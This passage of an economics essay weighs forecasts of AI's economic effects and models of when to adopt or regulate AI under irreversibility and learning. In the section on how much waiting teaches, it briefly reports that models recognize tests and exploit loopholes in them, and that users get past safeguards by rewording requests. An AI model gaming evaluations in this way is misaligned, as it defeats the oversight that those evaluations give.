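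People who expect fast progress have been wrong too, in the other direction. *AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander helped to write, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Nobody can grade its central events yet, but some of its authors took part in a survey in which 413 people forecast AI's progress during 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st and Thomas Larsen 16th. They did well at forecasting scores on a test of hacking skill, which rose faster than the average forecast, and public attention to AI, which grew more slowly than the average forecast. They did worst at forecasting scores on a test of AI research skill, where they expected too much progress. The project named only staff who agreed to it, so these ranks may overstate how well the group did. The ranks are still good evidence that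 people who know the subject wrote the scenario, but they don't show that its later events are likely.

### From abilities to the economy

A correct forecast of the technology can still lead to a wrong forecast of its economic effects. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for extending trends in computing power, expected economic growth to speed up as well. The Foundation for American Innovation found no visible break from trend in American growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, as the housing bubble began, and in 2021, as the country recovered from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged the puzzle in his 2024 book.

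Most economists who have considered AI expect something similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts made between October 2025 and February 2026 by 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The economists gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario for 2030, in which AI can finish five-day coding tasks and run research laboratories with some supervision, and 14% to a "rapid" one, in which it can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Yet in the full working paper, every group's median forecast is growth of 2.5% a year, the same as Cowen's. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) describes a spring 2026 survey by the institute in which about 80% of each group expected little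 to have changed by the end of 2030.

The economists gave good reasons why much better machines might leave growth almost unchanged, including the decades that firms needed to make use of electricity, shortages of chips and power, aging populations and trade wars. But InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) raises the possibility that respondents anchored on the historical figures the researchers showed them. Respondents also had to choose the scenario that would come closest, so they couldn't answer that all of them were wrong. Agreement among 80% of a group doesn't show that its past forecasts were accurate, and the forecasts for 2030 can't be scored until then.

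Even for the rapid scenario, the economists' forecasts were fairly moderate. The median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labor force, down from 62.6% in 2025. But they gave an 80% chance that growth would be between 1.0% and 7.0%, a range that includes both stagnation and the fastest sustained growth in American history. In Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), Cowen highlighted a finding that only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts came from disagreement about AI's capabilities. So even if everyone agreed on how capable AI would be in 2030, economists would still disagree almost as much about its economic effects. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal survey in which 16 leading economists were also split over jobs, with eight expecting no net change, five expecting losses and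 three expecting gains.

Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* helps to explain why the range is so wide. Although he grants that nobody knows the final result, and expects many of his own views to turn out wrong, he builds a model of the weak links that hold back growth. In its simplest form, the economy needs easy tasks, which machines can take over, and hard tasks, which they can't. The two kinds complement each other, so having more of one is of limited use without the other. If easy tasks make up a share *s* of the economy's costs, and AI makes them free and unlimited, output rises by a factor of

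1/(1 − s).

With *s* at 30%, output rises by 43%, which adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth if spread over 20 years. With *s* at 90%, output rises tenfold, which adds about 12 points a year. Jones mentions that a desktop computer is now almost 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the 1970s, but economists haven't become 100 million times as productive, because they still have to choose the question and design the model. His formula shows what someone has to believe to expect an explosion in growth, which is close to what Hayek called a pattern prediction. It doesn't predict growth itself, since nobody knows how large *s* will become or how fast.

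Jones later worked with Korinek and others at Anthropic on a more detailed model, presented in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek et al., 2026). The model starts from assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it, how much time it saves, and how far it replaces workers instead of helping them. From these it calculates growth, wages and unemployment up to 2030.

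| Scenario | Annual growth by 2030 | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | Effect on work | Comparable forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.4% | 1.6% higher | Unemployment up by 0.1 points | Acemoglu; OECD |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 8.3% higher | 4% fewer cognitive jobs | Banks and consultancies in 2023 |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 32% higher | Almost one in five cognitive workers unemployed | *AI 2027*; models of growth after AGI |

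Korinek and colleagues say the scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. When they put the median answers from a survey of 10,980 American adults into the model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. The model leaves out catastrophes, financial crises and rapid progress in robotics. The researchers work for, or with, a company that sells AI, though their modest scenario is close to the estimates of well-known skeptics.

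The most useful result for policy is that almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. The calm labor market of 2026 is therefore expected in every scenario, so it can't show which one is under way.

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle raises a different objection, that models like this calculate how much more people could produce but not what they will want it for. A scribe in 1450 might have expected printing to drive all future growth, yet printing is now 0.5% of the British economy and electricity generation about 2%. Later growth came from work on problems that the new technologies had made it possible to tackle. Coyle's own guess, that value will shift toward human relationships, is as hard to check in advance as the forecasts she criticizes.

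### Effects on how people live

Social forecasts are the hardest to score, because people often can't agree afterwards on what happened. In the institute's spring 2026 panel, 68.4% of experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. On making difficult decisions, 58.3% of experts expected improvement, compared with 36.9% of the public. There is no agreed measure of either ability, so people may still disagree in 2046 about which forecasts were right.

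Researchers can avoid some of this by asking about quantities that someone measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* includes a question about the share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies who have at most a year of experience. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023 and is now about 7%, and the median expert expects it to stay there through 2040. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, panelists' forecasts of what rapid progress might do for health included a ten-year jump in life expectancy. Statistics offices will be able to check both forecasts. But a hiring figure captures little of what it is like to be 23 and unable to start a career, which is the kind of effect people have in mind when they worry about AI and society.

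### "We Must Act Now"

*We Must Act Now*, a July 2026 statement organized by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, starts from the same uncertainty as Cowen but draws a different conclusion. The statement, which is 88 words long according to The Next Web, says that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years. It says this could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, with risks such as large-scale job losses and opportunities such as much higher living standards. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics of such AI and to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer it so that it complements people and benefits society.

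More than 200 people signed the statement before publication, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the number at almost 2,000 two days later. The Nobel laureates who signed include Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and, as The Decoder reports, Joseph Stiglitz and Ben Bernanke. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. Tyler Cowen did too, according to Axios and the Cato Institute. His signature is compatible with agnosticism, because the statement contains no forecast beyond "may" and "could" and doesn't name any policy.

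*We Must Act Now* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement that accompanied the statement, gives the organizers' case for preparing. Cunningham, a researcher at METR, compared the situation to driving in fog. Korinek, who thinks AI may leave societies only a few years to adapt, added that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." The reasoning is that change may come faster than institutions can be built, so a government has to start building them before it knows whether it will need them. This argument requires only that the chance of such change is not tiny and that the expense of preparing is small compared with the harm of being unprepared. Better statistics are easily cheap enough to meet that condition, but a large new agency might not be.

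Brynjolfsson has argued for measurement. When he launched his dashboard of employment data, he said that "we are flying blind" into one of history's most consequential periods (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘We are driving in the fog’*). A week before the statement, Torsten Slok, who did not sign it, pointed out that people don't agree on what to measure. Two of the five common measures of a job's exposure to AI use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. The other three use human experts' judgments of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and counts of job advertisements that mention AI. The measures differ most for jobs such as telemarketer, tax preparer and writer.

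Slok's objection is a good one, but measurement is still useful. The measures differ partly because some show what AI could do and others show what workers use it for, and both are worth knowing. It is a mistake to sort jobs into "exposed" and "safe" by one measure and treat the result as fact. Brynjolfsson's finding that young people's employment is falling in exposed jobs depends on such a sorting. Data on employment and wages in each occupation are a safer basis for policy because they don't require sorting jobs by exposure.

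Others rejected the statement because of its last clause. The economist John Cochrane asked how policymakers could steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. On the Cato Institute's podcast, he said that people can react to problems "in real time if and when they occur", as they did with the dangers of early aircraft. This works if the problems show up early, but in the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, they mostly show up after 2027. A legislature that waited for clear evidence in 2028 and took two years to pass a law would respond in 2030, when almost a fifth of cognitive workers are already out of a job in the extreme scenario. Cochrane also predicts that our grandchildren will be dramatically better off if AI fulfills its promise. He may be right, but he bases this on earlier inventions, and the two sides disagree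 about whether AI resembles them.

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, refused to sign the statement because he didn't want to lend his name to whatever policies the organizers might propose later. He also objects to steering AI because he thinks nobody can tell in advance whether an invention will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted the end of human radiologists within a few years, but hospitals went on to hire more of them. Smith concludes that a panel steering AI research toward helpful uses would hand out rewards and punishments almost at random. This is a strong argument against Acemoglu, who helped revise the statement and wants to redirect research in this way. It is a weak argument against unemployment insurance, which pays people who lose a job whatever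 the cause. Smith does want governments to act on AI's security threats, which he evidently thinks they understand well enough.

Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's friend and co-author, also declined to sign the open letter and rewrote its text in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*. He kept the call to understand AI's economics but replaced the clause about steering with one about building "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively". The difference is smaller than McAfee suggests, because a government can respond quickly only if it already collects the statistics and has staffed the benefit offices it needs. He and the signatories disagree much more about whether to restrict or redirect AI before anyone knows its effects than about whether to prepare for them.

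### Planning for several futures

People who can forecast the direction of a change but not its size or date can still plan if they plan for more than one outcome. In scenario planning, an organization describes a few futures that differ in ways that matter for its decisions, assesses how each of its options would do in each future, and looks for early signs of which one is arriving. It doesn't need to assign probabilities to them. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. Its planners had worked through a scenario in which oil prices rose suddenly before this happened in 1973, and by their account this helped Shell react faster than its rivals.

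In the institute's survey, 71.8% of the economists supported retraining for people who leave jobs at high risk of automation. The economists thought it would raise labor force participation in 2030 by one percentage point in the rapid scenario, or about 2.76 million people. But they expected participation to fall by 3.5 points in that scenario, from 62.6% to 59.1%, so retraining would offset less than a third of the decline. A government that considered several scenarios, rather than only the most likely one, would also want a policy it could expand quickly if the rapid scenario occurred.

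A law could automatically extend unemployment benefits when unemployment rises, for example, one percentage point above its average for the past three years. The United States already has a program like this for recessions. In Anthropic's modest scenario, AI adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment, too little to trigger the extension, so the law would cost almost nothing. In the extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 12%, and payments would begin long before that without a new vote. An ordinary recession would also trigger the extension, but people who lose their jobs in a recession need the money too. Legislators would have to choose the threshold carefully, but they wouldn't have to predict which scenario was coming or settle which measure of exposure to AI is best.

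Scenarios can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true exactly as written. A reader of *AI 2027* may remember the year and forget that it was one possibility among many. Comparing several scenarios reduces that danger, but it can't reveal a future that none of the planners imagined. Automatic rules also depend on a warning that comes early enough to act on. A rise in unemployment appears in monthly statistics while there is still time to help people, but if somebody used AI to make and release a dangerous virus, the first warning might be the outbreak.

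## When irreversible harm favors waiting

When a harm may give no early warning, a government has to decide before it appears whether to hold the technology back. In the 1970s, economists studying threats to the environment found that waiting can be the better choice even for someone who cares only about average results, provided that more information is coming and one of the choices is irreversible.

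### The value of keeping a choice open

The French economist Claude Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. The government can still build the road later if it leaves the forests standing, but once it clears them, it can't get them back within anyone's lifetime. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average and choose the option with the highest total will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. This method ignores that planners will know more later and can act on that knowledge only if the forest is still there. Economists call the extra value of keeping later choices open "option value". Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about development that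 permanently damages the environment.

Suppose a new technology is safe with probability 0.8. Deploying it now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period it earns 50 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful, and nobody can withdraw it. Waiting gives up the 10 but reveals the truth before the second period, so society then deploys the technology only if it is safe.

| Choice | If safe (80%) | If harmful (20%) | Expected value |
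|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with no way back | 60 | −90 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 50 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Deploy now, and withdraw if harmful | 60 | 10 | 50 |

Irreversible deployment would pass a cost-benefit test if it were compared only with doing nothing, because 30 is more than zero. But waiting is worth 40. Waiting without learning anything would be worth 20, so the information is worth another 20. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule that a business should invest only when the loss from delay exceeds the expected value of the information that would arrive in the meantime. Here the loss from delay is 10 (30 minus 20) and the information is worth 20, so society should wait.

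To find the probability of safety *p* at which the two choices are equally good, set the value of deploying now equal to the value of waiting:

10 + 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 50*p*

The 50*p* cancels, which leaves 100(1 − *p*) = 10, so *p* = 0.9. Society should wait if the chance of harm is above 10% and deploy if it is below. The eventual benefit of 50 doesn't affect this threshold because society gets it either way if the technology is safe. Someone who raises their estimate of that benefit from 50 to 500 therefore has no new reason to hurry unless the early benefits also go up, as they often would in practice.

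The last row of the table shows how much the decision to wait depends on whether the harm is irreversible. Society should deploy a technology at once if it can withdraw a harmful one before it does damage. If withdrawal fails with probability η, deploying now is worth 50 − 20η, and waiting is better only when η is above one half.

Some AI deployments are easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off. A company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, can't recall them, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They add that openly released models greatly benefit research and people with few resources, so the early gains from an open release may also be large. Still, a government that accepts the argument from option value should examine an open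 release more carefully than a hosted service. A hosted service may also be hard to reverse, because thieves may copy the weights, or schools and hospitals may come to depend on it.

Development itself may be irreversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes it is, because "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always know how to." If the danger comes from the knowledge alone, delaying release would be too late, and only delaying research would keep the choice open.

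Irreversibility doesn't always favor waiting. The original proofs dealt with simple choices, such as whether to build, and economists have since argued over whether the result extends to choices about how much to build. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than many of them thought, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

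### Why a faster technology may call for slower adoption

The two-period example treats the whole economy as one decision. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may also turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage and tries to switch back, but some can't. They suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of language models even after the models clearly harmed learning.

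At the start nobody knows whether a disaster lies ahead, but each year without one makes it less likely. In the version that Acemoglu and Lensman use for their numbers, a sector should switch when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [O/(r − g) + (D − 1)N/(r − h)].

N and O are a sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the probability that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the total loss to a trapped sector, which is the old technology's future output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. D is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, r is society's discount rate, and g and h are the growth rates of the old and new technologies.

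Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, they assume it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

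The model produces several results, and each depends on its own assumptions.

| Result | Assumptions that produce it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Some sectors should wait even though the new technology is already better | Some of them couldn't switch back, and time reveals the danger | If every sector could switch back, each should adopt as soon as it gains |
| Adoption should be gradual | Sectors differ in how much damage they could suffer | Identical sectors would all switch on the same date |
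| Adoption should speed up later | Quiet years make a disaster less likely, so more dangerous sectors become acceptable | A disaster would send every sector that could leave back to the old technology |
| Faster growth can slow adoption | Damage exceeds the technology's output and grows with its abilities | With damage smaller than output, faster growth speeds adoption up |

Two things explain the last result, which seems backwards because a better technology ought to be worth having sooner. First, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Second, when output grows almost as fast as society discounts it, most of the technology's value lies far in the future. A few years' delay then loses only a small part of the total, while being stuck with the damage permanently loses a great deal. With a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6% a year has a present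 value of 71 times the first year's loss. If it grows by 3.8%, the multiple is 500. The result is logically sound, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the growth rate being just below the discount rate.

In the model, faster growth in the new technology delays adoption in dangerous sectors but brings it forward in the safest ones. The safest sectors should switch after about 18 years when the technology grows by 2.6%, and after only nine years when it grows by 3.8%.

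The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on the example's assumptions and are not a timetable for AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one and is only about 13% better after 20 years at the slower growth rate, so society loses little by waiting. If it started out 50% better, roughly a tenth of the sectors should switch immediately, and the last ones after just under 30 years. Acemoglu and Lensman say the values they put in are hugely uncertain. The model is more useful for showing which facts matter than for setting dates, and it gives more support to different rules for different uses than to a single date for the whole economy.

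### What private firms leave out

A firm deciding whether to adopt AI makes the same calculation, but counts only the damage it would suffer itself. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a firm's use of the technology would do society damage worth four times the firm's output, but the firm would bear only half of that damage, so it adopts the technology too early. This is the problem of externalities that Hayek recognized in factory smoke, except that nobody yet knows whether AI will do the damage.

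Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention a social media platform that profits from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. The platform itself has little reason to wait, so it may adopt AI before firms in a sector where AI would be much safer for society but riskier for the firms. A tax on every use of AI would delay all firms but couldn't correct the order. Taxes that differ by sector could, but only if officials knew the likely damage in each sector.

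Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a cruder rule, which they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors with low potential damage may adopt freely, while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation, and compare it with the European Union's special requirements for high-risk uses of AI. A regulator still has to know roughly which uses are the most dangerous, but that is far less than a comprehensive plan requires. A regulator who misjudges the danger could keep out a valuable use or allow a harmful one.

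Firms may also know more than the regulator about their own systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a regulator who doesn't know what a firm has learned or exactly what it wants. In their model, society can learn by waiting or by scaling up the technology, which is irreversible. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it ran the technology itself. The firm may go slower. Because the firm is more willing than society to gamble, it has probably learned something worrying if it holds back, so the regulator has no reason to object.

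Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy gives society a better worst-case result than this one, across everything the firm might know or want. They also prove that, among policies that match it, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give in will plan accordingly. The proofs assume that somebody can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, which they leave as open questions.

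### What delay costs

Delay also causes irreversible harm. If AI would have helped to find a cancer treatment in 2030 and a rule delays it until 2035, patients whom the treatment would have saved die in the meantime. In the two-period example, the 10 that society gives up by waiting should include this loss. If the correct figure is 25, deploying now is worth 45 and waiting is still worth 40, so society should go ahead. The break-even probability of safety falls from 0.9 to 0.75. The logic of option value still holds, but the advice can reverse, so anyone who counts irreversible harm from AI also has to count irreversible harm from doing without it.

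The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread concern about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), now makes this case about superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will eventually die and superintelligence might greatly lengthen their lives. In the paper's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe is as high as 97%. For example, if people have 40 years left on average and success would give them 1,400, a 3% chance of success gives an expected 42 years. This model ignores how the gains would be shared and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth, but later models in the paper take some of this into account.

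The conclusion depends heavily on whose lives count. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths. If only people now alive matter, a year's delay is justified when it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Bostrom explicitly sets this wider view aside, so his paper can't settle what a government should do, but it does show that people would die during the wait for safety whom superintelligence might have saved.

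In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so he is one of the living people whose interests Bostrom counts. He and Bostrom disagree less about the value of a longer life than about whether rushing is a sensible way to get one.

For many of the parameter values Bostrom tries, the best course is to move quickly to build a capable system, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. A pause at that point makes sense if researchers learn most from a system they can test. It also requires the developer to keep the system contained and its rivals to hold off. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

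### Odds that nobody knows

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner initially assigns a 20% probability to disaster, and knows how fast one would arrive and how often sectors would be stuck with the new technology. These probabilities are risk in Knight's sense, or at least degrees of belief in Savage's. People who invoke radical uncertainty deny that anyone has such numbers for AI. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) made the same point about climate change, which is also a one-off event.

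The objection is correct, but a decision often requires only knowing which side of the break-even point the probability is on. Someone who can say only that the chance of safety in the two-period example is between 0.6 and 0.85 should wait, because waiting is better at every probability in that range. If their range is instead 0.7 to 0.95, the comparison doesn't settle whether to wait, and they may have to use a rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as maximin. The problem is worse under ignorance, because the loss of 100 in the example is one that somebody has thought of, and the calculation leaves out losses that nobody has imagined.

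Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst-case guarantee protects the regulator against surprises about the firm, but the difficulty remains because the regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is beneficial.

How soon a danger would appear matters as much as how likely it is. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a year without a disaster is evidence of safety because a dangerous technology could have caused one in that year. But some dangers of AI might appear only once systems pass a certain level of ability. Ten years without a disaster from weaker systems would then be very little evidence about the first system above that level, and a planner who had grown more confident each year would be most confident when the danger began.

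### How much waiting teaches

The two-period example assumes that waiting reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, but real research can miss harm. Suppose that if the technology is harmful, a period of study detects the harm with probability *q*, and that society deploys the technology unless the study finds harm. Waiting is then worth 20 + 20*q*. Deploying now is worth 30, so waiting is better only if the study would detect more than half of harmful technologies.

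Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. They argue that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. The assumption is reasonable for dangers that experts can test for before release, but not for those that laboratory tests can't reveal, such as the effects of ten years of AI tutoring on a generation of schoolchildren. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that when learning requires real use, the case for delay can become a case for faster adoption.

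Laboratory testing of AI has also become harder. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. They report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. This lowers *q*, which weakens the case for delaying to run today's tests and strengthens the case for funding better ones.

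In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety protocols. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that, with hindsight, the call was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is fair evidence about what a pause would have gained, but weaker evidence that rejecting it was a good decision at the time. In the two-period example, deploying now is the wrong choice even though it turns out well four times out of five.

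### The evidence dilemma

For governments the problem usually takes a different form, because AI is already spreading while they decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) had already described the dilemma, and added that a sudden leap in AI's abilities might make it impossible to limit the harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) took up the idea for a state government, and in July 2026 the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave much the same warning in its *Preliminary Report*.

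In the economists' models, waiting means holding back the technology. In political debate, people who want to wait for evidence usually mean holding back regulation while the technology spreads. Both groups can appeal to option value, the first because released models are hard to recall and the second because laws are hard to repeal. To choose between them, a government has to compare how easily particular decisions can be undone. A reporting requirement that expires after two years is easier to undo than the publication of a model's weights, but a large licensing agency may be nearly as permanent as the technology, because it employs staff and its rules benefit established companies.

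Rules can also go out of date without anyone repealing them. Some governments require extra precautions for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers a question, which the threshold doesn't measure. Bengio and colleagues use this as an example of AI changing faster than the law. It is a reason not to fix a technical threshold in a statute, but not a reason to deny a regulator the power to revise one. For this reason, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regular review as the default. It also recommends separate preparation for extreme outcomes, after which there may be no chance to revise anything.

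Waiting for evidence makes little sense if nobody is collecting it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that regulation should first help people find and study the risks. They point out that calls for stronger evidence helped delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and on fossil fuels in the 1980s, which protected those industries. These cases don't prove that everyone who asks for evidence about AI is stalling, but they suggest a fair test of whether they are, which is whether they will also support requiring companies to produce it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, go further and call for radical efforts to keep governments' options open before transformative AI arrives.

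Several AI companies faced this dilemma in 2025, when they tested new models and couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. They released the models anyway, but added safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. This kept most of the early benefits, and the companies could relax the safeguards later if better tests showed that the models were harmless. But this approach depends on the safeguards working, and Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

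## When learning through use favors faster adoption

A company can search for such loopholes before it releases a model, but its customers will soon try things its testers never thought of. If people discover a technology's dangers mainly by using it, a government that holds the technology back cuts off the evidence it is waiting for. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, built his paper around this possibility in reply to Acemoglu and Lensman, who assumed that time alone reveals harm.

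### A regulator who learns from use

In Gans's model, a regulator chooses what share of the economy will use AI in each of two periods, x₁ in the first and x₂ in the second. If everyone uses AI, society gains b per period. The technology is harmful with probability μ, in which case full use also does damage d per period. Since d is larger than b, a regulator who knew the technology was harmful would allow no use. The regulator values a gain in the second period at δ times the same gain in the first, with δ between zero and one.

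Gans uses "lab learning" for research that detects a harmful technology with some fixed probability λ, whether or not anyone uses it. If the regulator instead learns through use, the probability of detection is x₁, the share of the economy using AI. Harm is certain to come to light if everyone uses the technology and can't come to light if nobody does. If no harm appears, the probability that the technology is harmful falls from μ to

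μ(1 − x₁)/(1 − μx₁).

A regulator who starts at 30% and sees no harm after half of the economy has adopted AI should lower her estimate to about 18%.

Suppose she can withdraw the technology after the first period. Full use from the start is then worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period, including any damage that occurs before the regulator knows about it. The last term is the benefit in the second period, which society gets only if the technology has turned out to be safe. Otherwise the regulator withdraws it and the second period is worth nothing. The total is positive when

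μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

(Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus.) A regulator who couldn't learn anything would go ahead only if μ were below b/d. With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, that limit is 25%, and learning through use raises it to about 39%. At a 30% chance of harm, she expects to lose 0.2 in the first period but gain 0.63 from the second, so she should let everyone use the technology.

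If nobody can withdraw the technology, everyone who adopts it in the first period is stuck with it. Learning then adds

δμ(d − b) × x₁(1 − x₁)

to the expected value. Here x₁ is the chance of detecting harm, and 1 − x₁ is the share of the economy that hasn't adopted AI yet and can still avoid it. The product is zero if nobody adopts, because the regulator learns nothing. It is also zero if everybody does, because it is too late for her to use what she has learned. She may therefore do best to let part of the economy go first. With the same values of b, d and δ, the best share to adopt AI in the first period is as follows.

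| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible | Lab finds half of harms, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 28% | 0% | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the regulator can withdraw AI, learning through use is never a reason to slow adoption, and it leads a moderately pessimistic regulator to go ahead. If she can't withdraw it, learning through use makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, as in the 20% case, and a mildly pessimistic one bolder, as in the 28% case. Lab learning is never a reason to hurry, because lab results don't depend on how many people use the technology.

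### Harms that a laboratory would miss

Gans thinks lab learning works well for drugs, building materials and other products that behave much the same in use as in a test. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to the product. His example is generative AI in schools, which may make students' work harder to assess and so discourage them at first, but may later give them new and more personal ways to learn. A short study could therefore lead schools to reject a useful tool. The opposite could happen with a new social media algorithm, which might pass a short test but change how people behave once millions of them use it.

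*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the paper, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. It concludes that the case for a pause rests on learning about harms during the pause. It is fair to hold anyone who proposes a pause to that standard. But experts can test for some dangers in a laboratory, such as an AI's help with growing a virus, and nobody should want to discover those through real use.

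Gans wrote in January 2024 about harms with precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. He associated catastrophic risk with AGI, not with the AI of the time, which he called prediction machines. He also left out the concentration of economic and political power, because he doubted that a regulator could learn much about it from laboratories or markets. The model therefore supports faster adoption most strongly when the harms at stake are ordinary economic and social ones.

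He also worries that even the prospect of regulation discourages useful work, and cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after it seemed that product liability might be extended. But he prefers remedies like liability, which make companies pay after harm has occurred, to restrictions in advance. The evidence is therefore awkward for his own position, since the possibility of more liability was apparently enough to discourage inventors.

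### The two-period example again

The earlier example had an 80% chance of safety, an early gain of 10, and a later gain of 50 or loss of 100. Waiting was the best choice when it revealed whether deployment was safe and nobody could undo a deployment. The ranking of the choices changes if only use reveals harm.

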